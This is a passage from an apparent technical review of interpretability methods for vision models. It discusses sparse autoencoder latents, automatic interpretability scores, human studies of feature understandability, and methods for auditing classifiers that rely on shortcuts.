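An edit can push activations outside their normal range. Joseph and colleagues set latents to 150 on every patch, which may produce tokens unlike any that occurred in training. They say this may be why some latents had diffuse effects. Smaller edits, or values transplanted from real images, reduce the risk, but a value that is normal for one latent can still be unusual in combination with the others.

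Random edits of the same size help distinguish a specific effect from general damage. In a toy network, *From Geometric Recovery to Causal Validation* (2026) compares how far an edit moves its target with how far it moves everything else on average. A ratio near 1 suggests general damage. The study also describes a false negative, in which a steering edit pushed in the wrong direction, ReLU set the result to zero, and the feature appeared to have no effect.

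Removing a latent can also understate its role if other features compensate. *Many Are My Names* (2026) describes how a language model can recover information removed at one token from another token. Vision transformers have similar redundancy. DINOv2's background patches carry information about a rabbit elsewhere in the image, so removing a latent only from the rabbit's patches might not change the answer. Likewise, if a dictionary has two latents for bridges, removing only one might have little effect. Removing related latents together on all tokens tests for this, though it also changes the activations more.

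Finally, editing one concept can change the output by changing the reading for another. In the earlier example with three concepts in two units, an image with stripes and a wheel has the activation (0.5, 0.87), and the reading for "wheel" is 0.5. Subtracting "striped", (1, 0), gives (−0.5, 0.87), which raises the reading for "wheel" to 1. A classifier using this reading would become more confident about the wheel, although the edit was supposed to change only the stripes.

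Correlated concepts cause the same problem even if their directions don't overlap. Most of the blond people in the celebrity photographs are women, so latents that are more active on blond people may include some for long hair or make-up. Removing these could also change how the network classifies gender. Comparing the edit with the removal of random latents doesn't rule this out, because most latents are unrelated to hair or gender. A better comparison would remove latents that are equally active on the same faces but represent something other than hair colour.

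## Do automatic scores show whether a feature has a clear meaning?

Editing a latent shows what it does, but nobody can edit and inspect tens of thousands of latents by hand, so researchers use automatic scores to judge whether a dictionary contains clear concepts. The usual scores for SAEs measure how accurately the dictionary reconstructs activations and how few latents it uses to do so. Newer scores compare the images that activate a latent, match latents to human labels, or test whether a description of a latent predicts its activation.

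### Reconstruction and sparsity

SAE papers nearly always report the number of latents active at once and R², the share of the variation in the activations that the reconstruction explains.

Neither number depends on what the images show. A dictionary with one atom for every activation in its training data would reconstruct each activation perfectly with a single active latent, but no latent would represent anything that two images have in common. This dictionary would reconstruct activations from new images poorly, but even a dictionary with a high R² on new data can have latents without a clear meaning.

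In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) tested this with artificial activations built from 3,200 known directions in a 100-dimensional space, with about 20 active at a time. They gave four kinds of SAE the correct dictionary size and number of active latents. When some directions were much more common than others, all four SAEs reached an R² of about 0.71. TopK recovered 43% of the directions, while BatchTopK, JumpReLU and Matryoshka recovered only 7–9%, nearly all of them among the most common.

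The test is probably harder than a vision SAE's actual task. If 20 random directions of equal strength are active in 100 dimensions, the other 19 typically change the reading for any one of them by about 0.44 of its strength. With 8 active directions in 768 dimensions, as in the large DINOv2 dictionary, the change is about 0.10. So the experiment shows that an SAE can fail despite a good R², but not how often this happens in practice.

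### Are the activating images alike?

Pach and colleagues proposed the monosemanticity score in *Sparse Autoencoders Learn Monosemantic Features in Vision-Language Models*. It measures how similar the images that activate a latent are to one another:

score = Σ aₙaₘsₙₘ / Σ aₙaₘ

Both sums run over all pairs of different images. The term aₙ is the latent's activation on image n, rescaled to between 0 and 1, and sₙₘ is the cosine similarity of images n and m, computed with a separate encoder, usually DINOv2. Suppose a latent has activations of 1, 1 and 0.5 on three images. If the similarity is 0.8 for the first two images and 0.2 for each of the other two pairs, the score is (0.8 + 0.1 + 0.1)/(1 + 0.5 + 0.5), or 0.5.

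To check the score against human judgement, Pach and colleagues showed people two sets of strongly activating images and asked which set was more focused on one thing. They put 1,000 such questions to 71 participants and took the majority of three answers to each question. The majority chose the set with the higher score 82.8% of the time. Agreement was 56.6% when the scores differed by less than 0.1, and 100% when they differed by more than 0.8.

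The pairs covered score differences from 0 to 0.9 about evenly. Latents in the study's SAEs had an average score of only about 0.2, so two latents picked at random would usually differ much less, and agreement would be lower. The question in the study was also about the similarity of images, which isn't quite the same as meaning. CLIP's latent for Brazil might score low because its images look so different, although its meaning is clear. A latent active on only two copies of the same photograph would score 1.

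The score also favours sparse features. In CLIP, the best latent of each SAE scored between 0.57 and 1.00, while the best of CLIP's own units scored 0.01 in every layer tested. In a hypothetical set of 1,000 images, 10 show parrots, any two parrot images have a similarity of 0.9, and all other pairs have a similarity of 0. A latent with a value of 1 on the parrots and 0 elsewhere scores 0.9. A unit with a value of 1 on the parrots, 0 on one other image and 0.5 on the rest scores 0.0003, even though it has the same top ten images. Most latents are zero on most images, unlike most of CLIP's own units, so sparsity alone probably explains much of the gap.

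A sparser SAE scores higher but is less accurate. Going from one active latent per image to 50 lowered the average score from 0.37 to 0.07 and raised R² from 0.31 to 0.75. A high score also doesn't guarantee that a latent has a precise effect. When Pach and colleagues strengthened a latent for golden retrievers in a model that describes images, the model could respond by mentioning dogs of any kind.

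### Matching latents to labelled concepts

Klotz and colleagues compared latents directly with human labels. They used two image collections. CUB contains bird photographs labelled with 312 attributes, such as bill shape, and COCO contains everyday scenes labelled with 80 kinds of object. For each collection, they trained SAEs with 128 to 4,096 latents on class tokens from CLIP and DINOv2.

One label may correspond to several latents. For example, one latent might respond to stripes and another to birds' bellies, or two might each cover some of the striped bellies. The method therefore looks for a small group:

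1. Record only whether each latent is active on each image, ignoring its strength.
2. Choose the latent whose active images best match the images with the label.
3. Set aside the labelled images it covers, and choose the latent that best matches the rest.
4. Count the concept as detected if any chosen latent is active. Stop at three latents, or earlier if another one wouldn't improve the result.

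The measure of success is F1, which equals 2PR/(P + R). Precision, P, is the share of detections that are correct, and recall, R, is the share of labelled images that are detected.

| Latents | Active on images | Precision | Recall | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1, 2 | 1 | 0.5 | 0.67 |
| B | 3, 4, 5 | 0.67 | 0.5 | 0.57 |
| A or B | 1, 2, 3, 4, 5 | 0.8 | 1 | 0.89 |

The method picks A first. Images 3 and 4 remain, and B covers both with one false alarm, so the method adds B.

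Groups chosen this way matched the labels better than single latents in every kind of SAE. When Klotz and colleagues instead took the ten latents with the best individual scores from a Matryoshka SAE with 256 latents, without setting aside the covered images, the corrected F1 on COCO was 0.08, compared with 0.34 for their method. The correction subtracts the score of an untrained SAE of the same size, because a larger dictionary offers more chances of an accidental match.

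They also trained a supervised linear probe for each label on the original activations. The probes matched the labels much better than any SAE's latents did, so the activations contained information about the labelled concepts that the SAEs had not captured in separate latents.

Some of this gap is unavoidable because a probe can give every unit its own weight, while the matching method can use only three latents and ignores how strongly they are active. Klotz and colleagues also tried a matching method that uses activation strengths. It was competitive on COCO with small dictionaries but did much worse on CUB, so ignoring activation strengths doesn't seem to be the main problem.

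### Changing one thing in a photograph

A latent can match a label without representing the concept that the label names. Klotz and colleagues found a latent that matched "sports ball", but all four of its top images were about tennis, and one contained no visible ball. Photographs of tennis usually contain a ball, so the labels can't easily distinguish a ball latent from a tennis latent. Researchers can test which it is by removing the ball from the picture and checking whether the latent still activates.

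They therefore used the image generator Flux2 to make two collections of image pairs. In synCUB, each pair shows the same bird before and after a change to one attribute, such as a breast pattern that changes from solid to spotted. It has 2,933 pairs covering 43 attributes. In synCOCO, the second image in each pair lacks one kind of object, such as an umbrella or a car. It has 2,534 pairs covering 79 kinds of object.

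Such edits often fail. The researchers inspected each synCOCO pair before keeping it, and rejected 36% of those that had passed an automatic check, mostly because part of the object was still there. For synCUB, they inspected only the pairs the automatic check had flagged. In a later blind review of 150 unflagged pairs, they rejected 10.7%, so roughly a tenth of the remaining synCUB pairs may be faulty.

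The score for these pairs, TAPAScore, uses the groups of latents found by matching. A group counts as active if any of its latents is active. For each pair, the change is 1 if the group switches on, −1 if it switches off, and 0 otherwise. TAPAScore is the average change for added attributes minus the average change for removed attributes.

Suppose an edit turns a solid belly into a striped one. If the "striped" group switches on and the "solid" group switches off, the pair scores 1 − (−1), or 2. If the "solid" group stays on, the pair scores 1. The synCOCO edits only remove objects, so the highest possible score there is 1. Scores on the two collections therefore aren't comparable.

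A latent that reacted to every edit could also score well, so Klotz and colleagues checked the groups for attributes that the edit should not have changed. With their recommended matching method, these groups switched on or off in 12% of cases on synCOCO and 21% on synCUB. The 21% error rate is substantial, although they describe these rates as low. Flaws in the edited images may explain some of the errors.

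Larger dictionaries often matched the labels better but responded worse to the edits. For a TopK SAE on CLIP's bird activations, matching improved up to 2,048 latents, while TAPAScore peaked early and then fell sharply. On COCO, three of the four kinds of SAE showed a milder version of this. A good match with the labels therefore didn't reliably predict a good response to the edits. Across all the SAEs trained on CLIP, the two scores rose together on the bird images but were almost unrelated on COCO when groups of latents were used.

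The advice to use moderate dictionary sizes may not apply to much larger training sets. CUB has only about 6,000 training images, and each supplied one class token, so an SAE with 4,096 latents had nearly as many latents as examples. For two kinds of SAE, reconstruction of new bird images got worse as the dictionary grew, which suggests overfitting. But overfitting can't fully explain the weaker response to edits, because on COCO the larger dictionaries reconstructed new images better and still responded worse to edits. The decline also depended on the network. It was milder for DINOv2, whose Matryoshka SAEs responded best to the bird edits at the largest sizes.

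### Do the scores notice training?

An SAE with random weights has learned nothing about the network's concepts, so a useful score should be clearly lower for it than for a trained SAE. Klotz and colleagues applied this test to several scores on CLIP, using an untrained TopK SAE and random activations.

| Score | Result |
|---|---|
| Matching with labels | Clearly lower for both controls |
| TAPAScore | Near zero for both controls |
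| Monosemanticity score | Changed little on either collection |
| FMS, which tests how well latents predict labelled attributes | Changed little on CUB, but fell on COCO |
| CKNNA, which tests whether images keep the same nearest neighbours | Higher for the untrained SAE than for trained ones |

A plausible explanation for the CKNNA result is that random weighted sums of many numbers roughly preserve the distances between activations, so an untrained SAE can keep neighbours together without separating concepts. Klotz and colleagues averaged the monosemanticity score over all latents, which they acknowledge it wasn't designed for. The score may still help rank the latents within one SAE, as the study with people suggests, but its average is poor evidence that the SAE has learned anything.

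Korznikov and colleagues used stricter controls, in which only part of the SAE was random and the rest was trained. They tested these controls only on language models, Gemma-2-2B and Llama-3-8B. The table shows results for BatchTopK SAEs on one layer of Gemma. "Probing" measures how accurately the best single latent predicts a labelled property of a text, where guessing scores 0.50. "Editing" measures whether adjusting latents changes one fact about a subject, such as which country Paris is in, without changing other facts.

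| SAE | R² | Probing | Editing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fully trained | 0.85 | 0.72 | 0.72 |
| Atoms kept close to random directions | 0.79 | 0.66 | 0.73 |
| Atoms fixed at random | 0.57 | 0.69 | 0.55 |
| Encoder rows fixed at random | 0.48 | 0.64 | 0.64 |

Another test measures whether a language model's description of a latent predicts which texts activate it. The SAE with atoms kept close to random directions scored 0.88, almost as high as the trained SAE's 0.90, while guessing would score 0.50. Korznikov and colleagues conclude that good results on these tests don't guarantee that an SAE has found meaningful features.

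The conclusion is sound, but the controls are less random than they seem. "Close" means a cosine similarity of at least 0.8 with the starting direction. An atom this close can still have a similarity of 0.6 with a meaningful direction perpendicular to its start, because 0.8² + 0.6² = 1. Two random directions in Gemma's 2,304 dimensions typically have a similarity of about 0.02, so an atom with 0.6 could have learned a great deal. When the atoms are fixed completely, the encoder still learns, and its latents can detect real concepts even though their atoms are arbitrary. With fixed atoms, the editing and reconstruction scores were much lower than for the trained SAE.

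For vision, Korznikov and colleagues compared the images that activated latents in trained and random SAEs at four layers of CLIP. Some trained latents at layers 3 and 9 had clearer meanings than the random ones, but many at layers 5 and 7 were ambiguous. Because this comparison has no scores, the evidence from Klotz and colleagues is more informative for vision. Korznikov and colleagues describe their results as a criticism of how researchers evaluate SAEs, not a verdict on SAEs.

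### Can a description predict the activation?

In 2023, Steven Bills and colleagues at OpenAI proposed testing a description of a language model's neuron by using it to predict the neuron's activations. Chiaburu, Motzkus and colleagues (2026), in *Verifying the Linear Representation Hypothesis*, adapted the idea to vision SAEs:

1. Divide each image into a 4-by-4 grid and have a model caption every square.
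2. Give a language model the captions from five strongly activating images, along with the latent's activation on each square, and ask what the squares with high activations have in common.
3. Give the language model that description and the captions from ten other images, five strongly activating and five random, and ask it to predict the activation on each square.
4. Compute the correlation between the predicted and real activations.

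Shuffling the captions as a control reduced the average correlation from 0.35 to about zero. The captions therefore carried useful information. But a caption may omit what a latent responds to, so a low score doesn't prove that the latent lacks a clear meaning.

A description can also score highly while missing part of a latent's behaviour. The language model described one DINOv2 latent as responding to green vegetation, and its predictions correlated with the real activations at 0.76. But in the examples used to write that description, the latent was as active on a square of blue and white sky as on a leaf.

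To compare the score with human judgement, Chiaburu and colleagues asked people to do the same task while looking at the images. They used answers from 16 participants on two latents, one for branches and one for water. For each image, they measured how well the language model's predictions and the people's predictions matched the real activations. Across 14 images, the two sets of scores had a correlation of 0.62 (95% confidence interval 0.13 to 0.87).

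Chiaburu and colleagues take this as evidence that the automatic score reflects how people perceive the quality of a concept. The interval ranges from a weak relationship to a very strong one. Most participants could also identify each latent's meaning, so the study can't show whether the score separates clear latents from unclear ones. It shows only that the same images tended to be easy or difficult for both the language model and the participants.

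They then scored three kinds of SAE, each with 12,288 latents, on three networks and three image collections. The table shows the average of the nine results for each kind.

| SAE | Latents active per patch | R² | Correlation of predicted and real activations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Basic, with L1 penalty | about 6,100 | 0.96 | 0.26 |
| TopK | about 2,400 | 0.94 | 0.08 |
| MP-SAE | 100 | 0.95 | 0.35 |

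All three reconstructed the activations about equally well, but their latents differed greatly in how well descriptions predicted them. This is direct evidence from vision that R² doesn't measure whether a latent has a clear meaning.

It is much weaker evidence about sparse dictionaries in general. The basic SAEs left about half of their latents active on every patch, although a patch token has only 384 or 768 numbers. This is probably because their encoders centred each latent's input around zero before applying ReLU, which by itself leaves about half the values positive, and because the L1 penalty was at least 100 times weaker than usual. The TopK SAEs also had several times as many active latents as the activations had dimensions. Only MP-SAE was sparse in the ordinary sense, and it had the highest average correlation.

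Chiaburu and colleagues also report that the scores were rarely strongly correlated. Only three pairs had a correlation stronger than 0.6, positive or negative, and none of these included the monosemanticity score or the prediction score. They conclude that no single label-free score is enough to verify an SAE's interpretability.

Their version of the monosemanticity score probably contributed to the disagreement. It divides by the number of image pairs instead of the total weight of those pairs, so a latent gets a low score just for being active on few images. In the parrot example, the score of the latent that is active only on the ten parrots would drop from 0.9 to 0.00008. This also explains why their scores were far lower than those of Pach and colleagues, and why DINOv2's own units, which are rarely zero, scored higher than the latents. Repeating the experiment with the original formula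 and sparser SAEs would show how much of the disagreement remains.

### Features that nobody has labelled

Defenders of SAEs can reply that human labels are incomplete, so a latent that matches no label may still represent something real. Klotz and colleagues suggest that some unmatched latents capture low-level or background properties. For example, the DINOv2 latents for motion blur and lighting would match nothing in COCO's list of objects.

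Labels can also be wrong or too specific. For "orange upperparts", three of the four images that most activated the matching latents showed orange birds without that label, because the orange was on the underside. The latents responded to the colour but not to its location. For "striped breast", one of the top images showed a striped bird that the annotators had mislabelled.

This reply is a good reason not to call a latent meaningless just because it matches no label, but it doesn't explain the gap between SAEs and supervised probes. The matching score measures how well latents detect each labelled concept, so additional unlabelled features don't change it. Noisy labels affect the probes too, although a probe can partly learn the annotators' habits, such as where on the bird they looked for orange. Missing labels also can't explain why larger dictionaries responded worse to edits, since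 the labels were the same for every size.

The reply also needs its own evidence, because any uninterpretable latent could be called a concept without a name. Researchers can test an unlabelled latent by describing it and predicting its activation on new images, or by making image pairs that differ only in the proposed property. If the latent represents lighting, its activation should change when a scene is relit but not when the objects are replaced under the same light. A latent that fails such tests could still represent something people have no words for, but these scores would provide no evidence that it does.

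## Can people understand the features?

Automatic scores don't test whether the people who are supposed to use the features understand them. Researchers can test this directly by showing people what activates a feature and asking them to predict how it will respond to a new image. If people predict one model's features better than another's, the first model is easier to interpret in at least that sense.

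### Nine models and a two-choice task

In *Scale Alone Does not Improve Mechanistic Interpretability in Vision Models*, Zimmermann, Klein and Brendel (2023) tested whether bigger models or more training data make units easier to understand. A network with more units may need less superposition, which gave some reason to hope so. They randomly chose 84 units from each of nine models, ranging from GoogLeNet, with 6.8 million parameters, to ConvNeXt-B, with 89 million. Two of the models were versions of CLIP trained on 400 million images. Participants did the same two-choice task as in Borowski's study, with nine strongly and nine weakly activating images as examples for each pair of new photographs.

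People were right about 80% of the time when shown photographs as examples, compared with 50% for guessing. Photographs again helped more than generated images. Neither model size nor training data improved accuracy. ConvNeXt and the vision transformer scored below GoogLeNet, which was almost a decade old, though most differences between models were not statistically significant.

The 80% figure also depends on an easy test, because one of the two new photographs was among the most activating in ImageNet and the other was among the least. Zimmermann and colleagues repeated the test on two models with photographs from the 99th percentile of each unit's activations, which still activate the unit more strongly than 99% of ImageNet does. Accuracy fell sharply, and the units people had understood best in the original test were not reliably the ones they understood best in the harder one. People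 had apparently learned to recognise the extreme end of a unit's range but had learned little about the rest of it.

Human tests are expensive, so *Measuring Per-Unit Interpretability at Scale Without Humans* (Zimmermann, Klindt and Brendel, 2024) replaces the participants in the two-choice test with a program. The program uses a measure of image similarity that matches human judgements well to pick the photograph that looks more like the strongly activating examples and less like the weakly activating ones. Its scores for individual units correlated with people's scores at 0.80, about as high as the noise in the human answers allows. It also correctly predicted which previously untested units 236 new participants would find easy or hard.

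Across 835 models and more than 70 million units, models that classified ImageNet more accurately tended to have lower average scores (correlation −0.54). However, a network with random weights also scored above chance, apparently because its units respond to colours. The score measures how alike a unit's activating images look, and they can look alike even if the network has learned nothing. A program can also outperform the people it replaces. In the small survey by Chiaburu and colleagues, the language model predicted the "water" latent's activations with a correlation of 0.88, while participants averaged 0.63.

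### Units against dictionary directions

Units may do badly in these tests because many are polysemantic, in which case a dictionary should help. Colin, Goetschalckx and colleagues (2024), in *Choosing the right basis for interpretability*, tested this using the two-choice task with 481 participants and two convolutional networks, ResNet-50 and VGG16. For each of 80 units per network, they took the 300 images that activated the unit most, used CRAFT to learn ten atoms from the layer's activations on those images, and kept the atom that was most often the strongest. Each participant saw either units or atoms.

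The weakly activating examples can reveal the answer, for instance if they all show monkeys and so does one of the two new photographs. Colin and colleagues therefore ran a second version, in which the weakly activating examples came from the same classes as the strongly activating ones, or from the nearest available categories in WordNet. The table shows the percentage of correct answers.

| | Units | Atoms |
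|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50, original task | 78.8 | 83.5 |
| ResNet-50, matched classes | 76.2 | 85.1 |
| VGG16, matched classes | 77.1 | 81.5 |

The shortcut doesn't explain the atoms' lead on ResNet-50, which grew from about 5 points to about 9 when the shortcut became harder to use. People understood atoms better in deeper layers than in shallower ones, while the trend for units was weaker and not statistically significant after correction for multiple tests. The atoms mattered to the networks' outputs at least as much as the units did.

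The comparison between networks changed too. Judged by units, the two networks are about equally interpretable. Judged by atoms, ResNet-50 is ahead. Colin and colleagues suggest that ResNet-50 spreads its concepts over more units, and measured this with an index. For a list of n non-negative numbers x, the index is

(√n − Σxᵢ / √(Σxᵢ²)) / (√n − 1)

The score is 1 if only one number in the list is nonzero and 0 if all are equal. The list (1, 1, 0, 0) scores 0.59. Atoms averaged 0.40 in ResNet-50 and 0.45 in VGG16, so those in ResNet-50 are a little less like single units. Colin and colleagues interpret this as a sign of more superposition in ResNet-50, but an atom can involve many units without overlapping any other atom, as in the layer rotated by 45 degrees.

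The experiment gives good evidence that a matched atom is clearer than the unit it came from, but less evidence about a dictionary for a whole layer. The images illustrating each atom came from a pool already chosen for the unit, which probably made them more alike. In an exploratory test, Zimmermann and colleagues applied their automatic score to two kinds of SAE and found no systematic advantage over the original layer.

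### What the shortcut was worth

Colin and colleagues (2026) measured this shortcut with the uninformative examples described earlier. The baselines were 60.0% for a ResNet-50 (95% confidence interval 58.1 to 62.0) and 53.6% for the transformer ViT-B/32 (51.3 to 55.9), so raw scores for the two models are not comparable.

In the 2023 study, the ResNet-50 scored 83% and the transformer 80%. Colin and colleagues subtract each model's baseline and conclude that the ranking reverses, because the transformer is about 26 points above its baseline and the ResNet-50 only 23.

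Another reasonable correction, instead of subtracting the baseline b, is to assume that people understand the unit in a share u of the trials and score at the baseline in the rest. Their overall score is then u + (1 − u)b, so u = (score − b)/(1 − b). This gives about equal results for the two models: 23/40, or 57.5%, for the ResNet-50 and 26.4/46.4, or 56.9%, for the transformer. The flaw therefore removes the evidence that the ResNet-50 is easier to interpret, but it doesn't show that the transformer is easier.

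### Pointing and describing

For their main experiment, Colin and colleagues designed two tasks with no wrong answer to rule out. They compared two transformers trained on class labels, ViT-S and the larger ViT-B, with four foundation models, meaning general-purpose models trained on large collections of images. These were DINOv2, DINOv3, CLIP and SigLIP, all about the size of ViT-B. For each model, they:

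1. Trained a TopK SAE on patch tokens from the last layer, with 38 latents active per token.
2. Trained a linear classifier to predict ImageNet classes from the same layer.
3. Took one image from each of 559 broad ImageNet categories and found the three latents that contributed most to the classifier's prediction.
4. Showed participants a generated image for each latent, nine strongly activating photographs, and a heat map for each photograph.
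5. Asked them either to click where the feature would appear in a new photograph, or to describe it briefly and rate their confidence from 1 to 5.

The heat maps came from RISE, a method that hides random parts of an image and records how the latent responds. They covered between 545 and 1,305 latents per model. The analysis used about 13,400 responses from the 377 participants who passed attention checks.

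The pointing score depends on how the clicked pixel ranks in the new photograph's heat map, and a pixel at the map's average value scores 50. Suppose 70% of the pixels are below the average. A pixel that ranks above 85% of the others is halfway between the average and the top, so clicking it scores 75. Clicking a pixel that ranks above only 35% scores 25, because it is halfway between the bottom and the average.

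Descriptions got two scores, fit and agreement. Fit is the CLIP similarity between the description and close-up crops of the nine photographs. Descriptions of other features average 0.19 on this measure. Agreement is how similar in meaning different people's descriptions of the same latent were. The last two columns of the table come from *Can Human Perceptual Similarity Alignment Improve Interpretability in Visual Representations?*, a shorter companion paper by Colin, Oliver and Serre. These columns show, as percentages, ImageNet accuracy and how often the model's judgments about broad categories matched people's.

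| Model | Pointing | Fit | Agreement | Confidence | Accuracy | Broad categories |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ViT-B | 86.0 | 0.273 | 0.519 | 3.61 | 78.9 | 50.6 |
| ViT-S | 80.3 | 0.274 | 0.493 | 3.43 | 78.2 | 47.5 |
| CLIP | 79.7 | 0.266 | 0.440 | 3.51 | 78.2 | 50.7 |
| DINOv3 | 79.6 | 0.260 | 0.458 | 3.41 | 83.9 | 43.3 |
| SigLIP | 71.4 | 0.253 | 0.443 | 3.38 | 80.0 | 40.8 |
| DINOv2 | 71.0 | 0.259 | 0.433 | 3.68 | 84.0 | 41.9 |

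ViT-B beat all four foundation models on pointing, fit and agreement. Because using CLIP to judge descriptions of CLIP's own latents could bias the results, fit was also scored with six other models. ViT-B still had the best fit among the models of its size, and SigLIP had the worst.

People's confidence was a poor guide to how well they did. They were most confident about DINOv2, which came last on pointing and agreement. Confidence correlated only weakly with fit (0.34) and agreement (0.30). This is a reason for caution about the many studies, including several of DINOv2, in which researchers decide from a latent's top images that its meaning is clear.

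### What goes with interpretability?

Colin and colleagues then looked for properties that might explain the differences between models. The table shows some of the correlations they report across the six models.

| Property of the model | Pointing | Fit | Agreement |
|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet accuracy | −0.48 | −0.60 | −0.48 |
| Segmentation accuracy | −0.54 | −0.77 | −0.69 |
| Telling whether patches share an object | 0.12 | 0.09 | −0.12 |
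| Agreement with people on fine visual similarity | −0.41 | −0.47 | −0.33 |
| Agreement with people on broad categories | 0.84 | 0.85 | 0.85 |
| Locality of activations | 0.91 | 0.99 | 0.82 |

Only the correlations in the last two rows are statistically significant. Locality is the index from the earlier study, applied to the pixels of a heat map instead of the units in an atom. It is high if a few pixels hold most of the activation. A latent that responds to one small region is easier for people to interpret than a diffuse one, for which they have to guess what the highlighted areas have in common.

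Researchers measure agreement on broad categories by asking people and models which of three images is the odd one out, such as a buffalo, a spider and some grass. Fine similarity concerns smaller differences, such as those between two species of butterfly. A model can apparently match people's judgments of fine similarity and still group things in ways that people find hard to follow.

Colin and colleagues conclude that interpretability is independent of how well a model performs. They suggest training models to have local features and human-like broad categories. They find DINOv3 encouraging because its training promotes local features and it beat DINOv2 by almost 9 points on pointing. But DINOv3's descriptions fitted hardly any better (0.260 against 0.259), and the two models differ in other ways too.

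### How far six models can take the argument

With six models, a correlation has to be stronger than about 0.81 to be statistically significant. The correlation between accuracy and pointing is −0.48, with a 95% confidence interval from about −0.93 to 0.54, so the data don't rule out a severe trade-off. The correlation across 835 models is also negative, although it comes from single units and the two-choice task, which allows the shortcut.

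The contrast between accuracy and broad categories also depends on the type of correlation. The paper reports 0.84 for broad categories and −0.48 for accuracy, and describes these as Spearman correlations, which use only the models' ranks. But the table of models yields those figures only with Pearson's formula, which uses the actual values. With ranks, the figures are 0.77 and −0.75, so broad categories and accuracy predict the pointing score about equally well, in opposite directions, and neither correlation is significant. The data don't support the claim that one matters and the other doesn't.

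Locality has the strongest correlations, but locality and the pointing score both depend on the same heat maps. A noisy heat map looks spread out, which lowers the model's locality, and it can also make a sensible click look wrong, so noise alone could make the two correlate. (The scoring rule has a slight opposite effect, since random clicks in the example above would average 40 instead of 50, and less if the activation were more concentrated.) The written descriptions are a partial check because their agreement score doesn't use heat maps, though participants saw heat maps before writing the descriptions.

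Colin and colleagues rescored the same clicks with heat maps from a second method, HSIC. ViT-B stayed first with 73.8, but DINOv3 scored 72.4 and CLIP 72.2, so its lead over them shrank from more than 6 points to less than 2. ViT-S fell to 69.2, below both. The finding that DINOv2 and SigLIP are harder to interpret than ViT-B holds up well with the HSIC maps. The finding about DINOv3 and CLIP depends much more on which heat maps are used, at least for pointing.

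Zimmermann and colleagues looked for a similar link in 2023 and found no reliable relation between how concentrated a unit's activation was and how well people understood it. They compared individual units, while the newer study compared the averages of six models, so both results could be right. Testing the link across individual latents within each model would provide far more data.

The latents also came from a single SAE recipe. The resulting SAEs explained about 71% of the variation (R²) in the activations of the two supervised models and 90% in SigLIP's. Colin and colleagues argue that reconstruction quality doesn't account for the results, since ViT-S and ViT-B have almost the same R² but differ by nearly 6 points on pointing. Across all six models, however, R² and pointing scores correlate at −0.76. One possible reason is that the supervised models' SAEs captured mainly the clearest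 concepts and left the others in the reconstruction error. Random starting weights are a smaller concern. When the researchers kept only latents that reappeared in a second training run, no model's pointing score changed by more than 3.3 points, and both supervised models stayed ahead.

The experiment covered only each model's last representation, so the ranking might differ in other layers. In the 2023 study, CLIP's units were easier to understand in later layers, while most other models showed no strong trend. Comparing models only at the last layer may therefore favor CLIP.

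The choice of latents probably favours the supervised models. All the latents were important for predicting ImageNet classes, the task ViT-B and ViT-S were trained on. When a latent represents a dog's head, people can easily spot the head in a photograph. DINOv2's latents for perspective or lighting would rarely be selected this way, and nobody knows whether people would find them easier or harder to understand. Repeating the experiment with latents chosen for their importance to depth estimation would test whether ViT-B's lead extends beyond naming objects.

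## Which method works best for auditing a model?

Auditing a model means looking for things it relies on but shouldn't. In image classifiers these are often shortcuts, cues that appear with a class in the training photographs but aren't part of what defines it. *Understanding Contextual Bias in Agricultural CNNs Through Hidden-Neuron Concept Induction* (2026) describes reliance on the background as the best-documented shortcut in natural images. For example, classifiers for wildlife cameras become much less accurate at locations missing from their training data.

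The table compares five methods as tools for this job. The column on use describes each method on its own, without a follow-up edit.

| Method | What the auditor supplies | What it returns | Can an unexpected concept surface? | Does it show that the model uses the concept? | How repeatable is it? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear probe | Labelled images for each concept | A score for how easily the concept can be read | No | No | High with the same images, but other images can give another direction |
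| CAV | Images with and without each concept | A direction and, with TCAV, a score for each class | No | Partly, since TCAV estimates the effect of a tiny change | Depends heavily on the chosen images |
| Unit labelling | Images, and a word list or captioning model | A name for each unit | Yes, if a unit responds to it and the method has a word for it | No | The units stay the same, but names change with the images, words and scoring rule |
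| Feature visualisation | Access to the network, and sometimes photographs | A picture for each unit or class | Yes, if someone recognises it in the picture | Only for a class unit, and only on artificial images | Varies with the starting image and settings |
| SAE | Many unlabelled images, and someone or something to name the latents | Thousands of latents with example images | Yes | No | Many latents differ between runs with different random starts |

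### A cow classifier that relies on grass

Suppose that 95% of the cows in a classifier's training photographs stood on grass. On new photographs, the classifier recognises 97% of cows on grass but only 60% of cows on beaches, and it mistakes 30% of horses on grass for cows. (The case and its numbers are invented.)

The first auditor suspects that the model relies on grass and can start without looking inside the network. Sorting the test photographs by background reveals the gap between 97% and 60%. Cows on beaches might also be smaller or further away, so the auditor pastes the same cows onto grass and sand, and the gap remains.

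A probe then detects grass in a late layer with 98% accuracy. This adds little, because a probe could do as well on a classifier that doesn't use grass to identify cows. A TCAV score of 0.9 for grass is more relevant, if the example pictures show grass without cows and the comparison pictures show other empty landscapes. Finally, the auditor subtracts the grass direction from the activations of horses on grass. The share of these horses mistaken for cows falls from 30% to 8%, while subtracting random directions of the same size leaves it at 29%. This is good evidence that the classifier uses grass to identify cows, and the auditor got it without an SAE.

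The second auditor doesn't suspect grass, and fits probes and CAVs for horns, brown coats, ear tags and fences. None of these can reveal a concept that isn't on the list. Labelling the units that contribute most to the cow score might produce the label "pasture", but if the network represents grass across 40 units that also respond to other things, perhaps none of the labels will include it. A generated picture for the class "cow" might contain green texture under the animal, which is a useful hint if the auditor doesn't dismiss it as scenery.

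An SAE gives the second auditor a better chance. The auditor ranks the SAE's latents by their contribution to the cow score and finds that one of the top 20 is active on grass. That latent might not represent grass. DINOv2's "Elsewhere" latents are active on the background because of a nearby animal, so the auditor should check whether this one is also active on empty fields. If the SAE's training images nearly always showed cows and grass together, it may have learned one latent for the pair, and photographs of cows indoors would help reveal that. Once "grass" is a plausible name, the second auditor can run the first auditor's tests.

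An auditor who suspects that a model relies on the background, but has no specific feature in mind, can also run an easy check by training a classifier on patches that contain mostly background. *Understanding Contextual Bias in Agricultural CNNs* cites earlier work in which such patches predicted the class better than chance in six of eight collections of farm images. This shows that the background was available as a shortcut in those collections, but not that any particular model used it.

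### Discovery and detection

The two auditors illustrate a distinction that *Position* (Peng, Movva and colleagues, 2025) uses to defend SAEs. It argues that SAEs may be mediocre at tasks where a person supplies the concept but are especially useful when the task is to find the concept.

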